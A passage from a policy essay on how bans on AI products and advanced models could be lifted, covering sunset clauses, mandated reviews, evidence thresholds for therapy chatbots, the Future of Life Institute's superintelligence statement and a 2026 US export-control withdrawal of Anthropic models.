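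If a ban has an expiry date, a deadlocked legislature could let it lapse even though nobody had shown the product to be safe. Companies might also wait for that date rather than pay for trials that could go badly. A legislature could deal with both problems by extending the ban automatically unless at least two registered trials had reported results by then.

Required reviews are less drastic. Vermont's council has to report once, and the European Commission has to review the EU's list of prohibited practices every year. But legislators can receive a report and do nothing about it. A stronger rule would require them to vote on its recommendations or state publicly what evidence is still missing. Companies and universities could then design their next studies to supply that evidence.

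Setting a threshold in advance adds the most to a study's value, because everyone then knows which results would count. For example, a state could let therapists prescribe a chatbot once the chatbot had passed two independent non-inferiority trials against human therapy. The state could also require that no more than a stated number of the first 3,000 supervised users suffer serious harm.

Studies have to be able to reach the threshold while the ban is in force. No trial of a banned chatbot is likely to be large enough to rule out a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 people, so requiring this would be as useless as the condition the court struck down in 1991. The state could instead lift the ban by expanding permitted use in stages.

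A fair objection to fixed thresholds is that companies will design their products to pass the chosen test and neglect whatever it leaves out. A threshold written in 2026 may also be a poor fit for the chatbots of 2030. The legislature could let an agency update the details, but that would make the promise less firm. A later legislature could always repeal the threshold, but it would have to do so by public vote.

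### Prohibitions on the most advanced AI models

Some proposals would ban the development of AI itself, not just particular uses, until there is evidence that it is safe. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far outperform humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

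The statement therefore includes a condition for lifting the ban, but it doesn't specify which scientists would have to agree or what tests should persuade them. Because the ban covers development, researchers would have to rely on theory and on experiments with weaker systems, which might behave differently. Supporters can answer that a mistake might be impossible to undo. If success had a value of 100 and failure a value of −10,000, then by the earlier calculation, going ahead would require more than 99% confidence in success. The statement also demands public support, which no safety result could secure by itself.

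On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were already on the market. The models returned on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, called the result a licensing system in practice. The government does not appear to have published any test that the models had to pass to return. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework for testing new models, according to The Information. Other developers therefore can't tell from the episode what evidence would keep their own models available.
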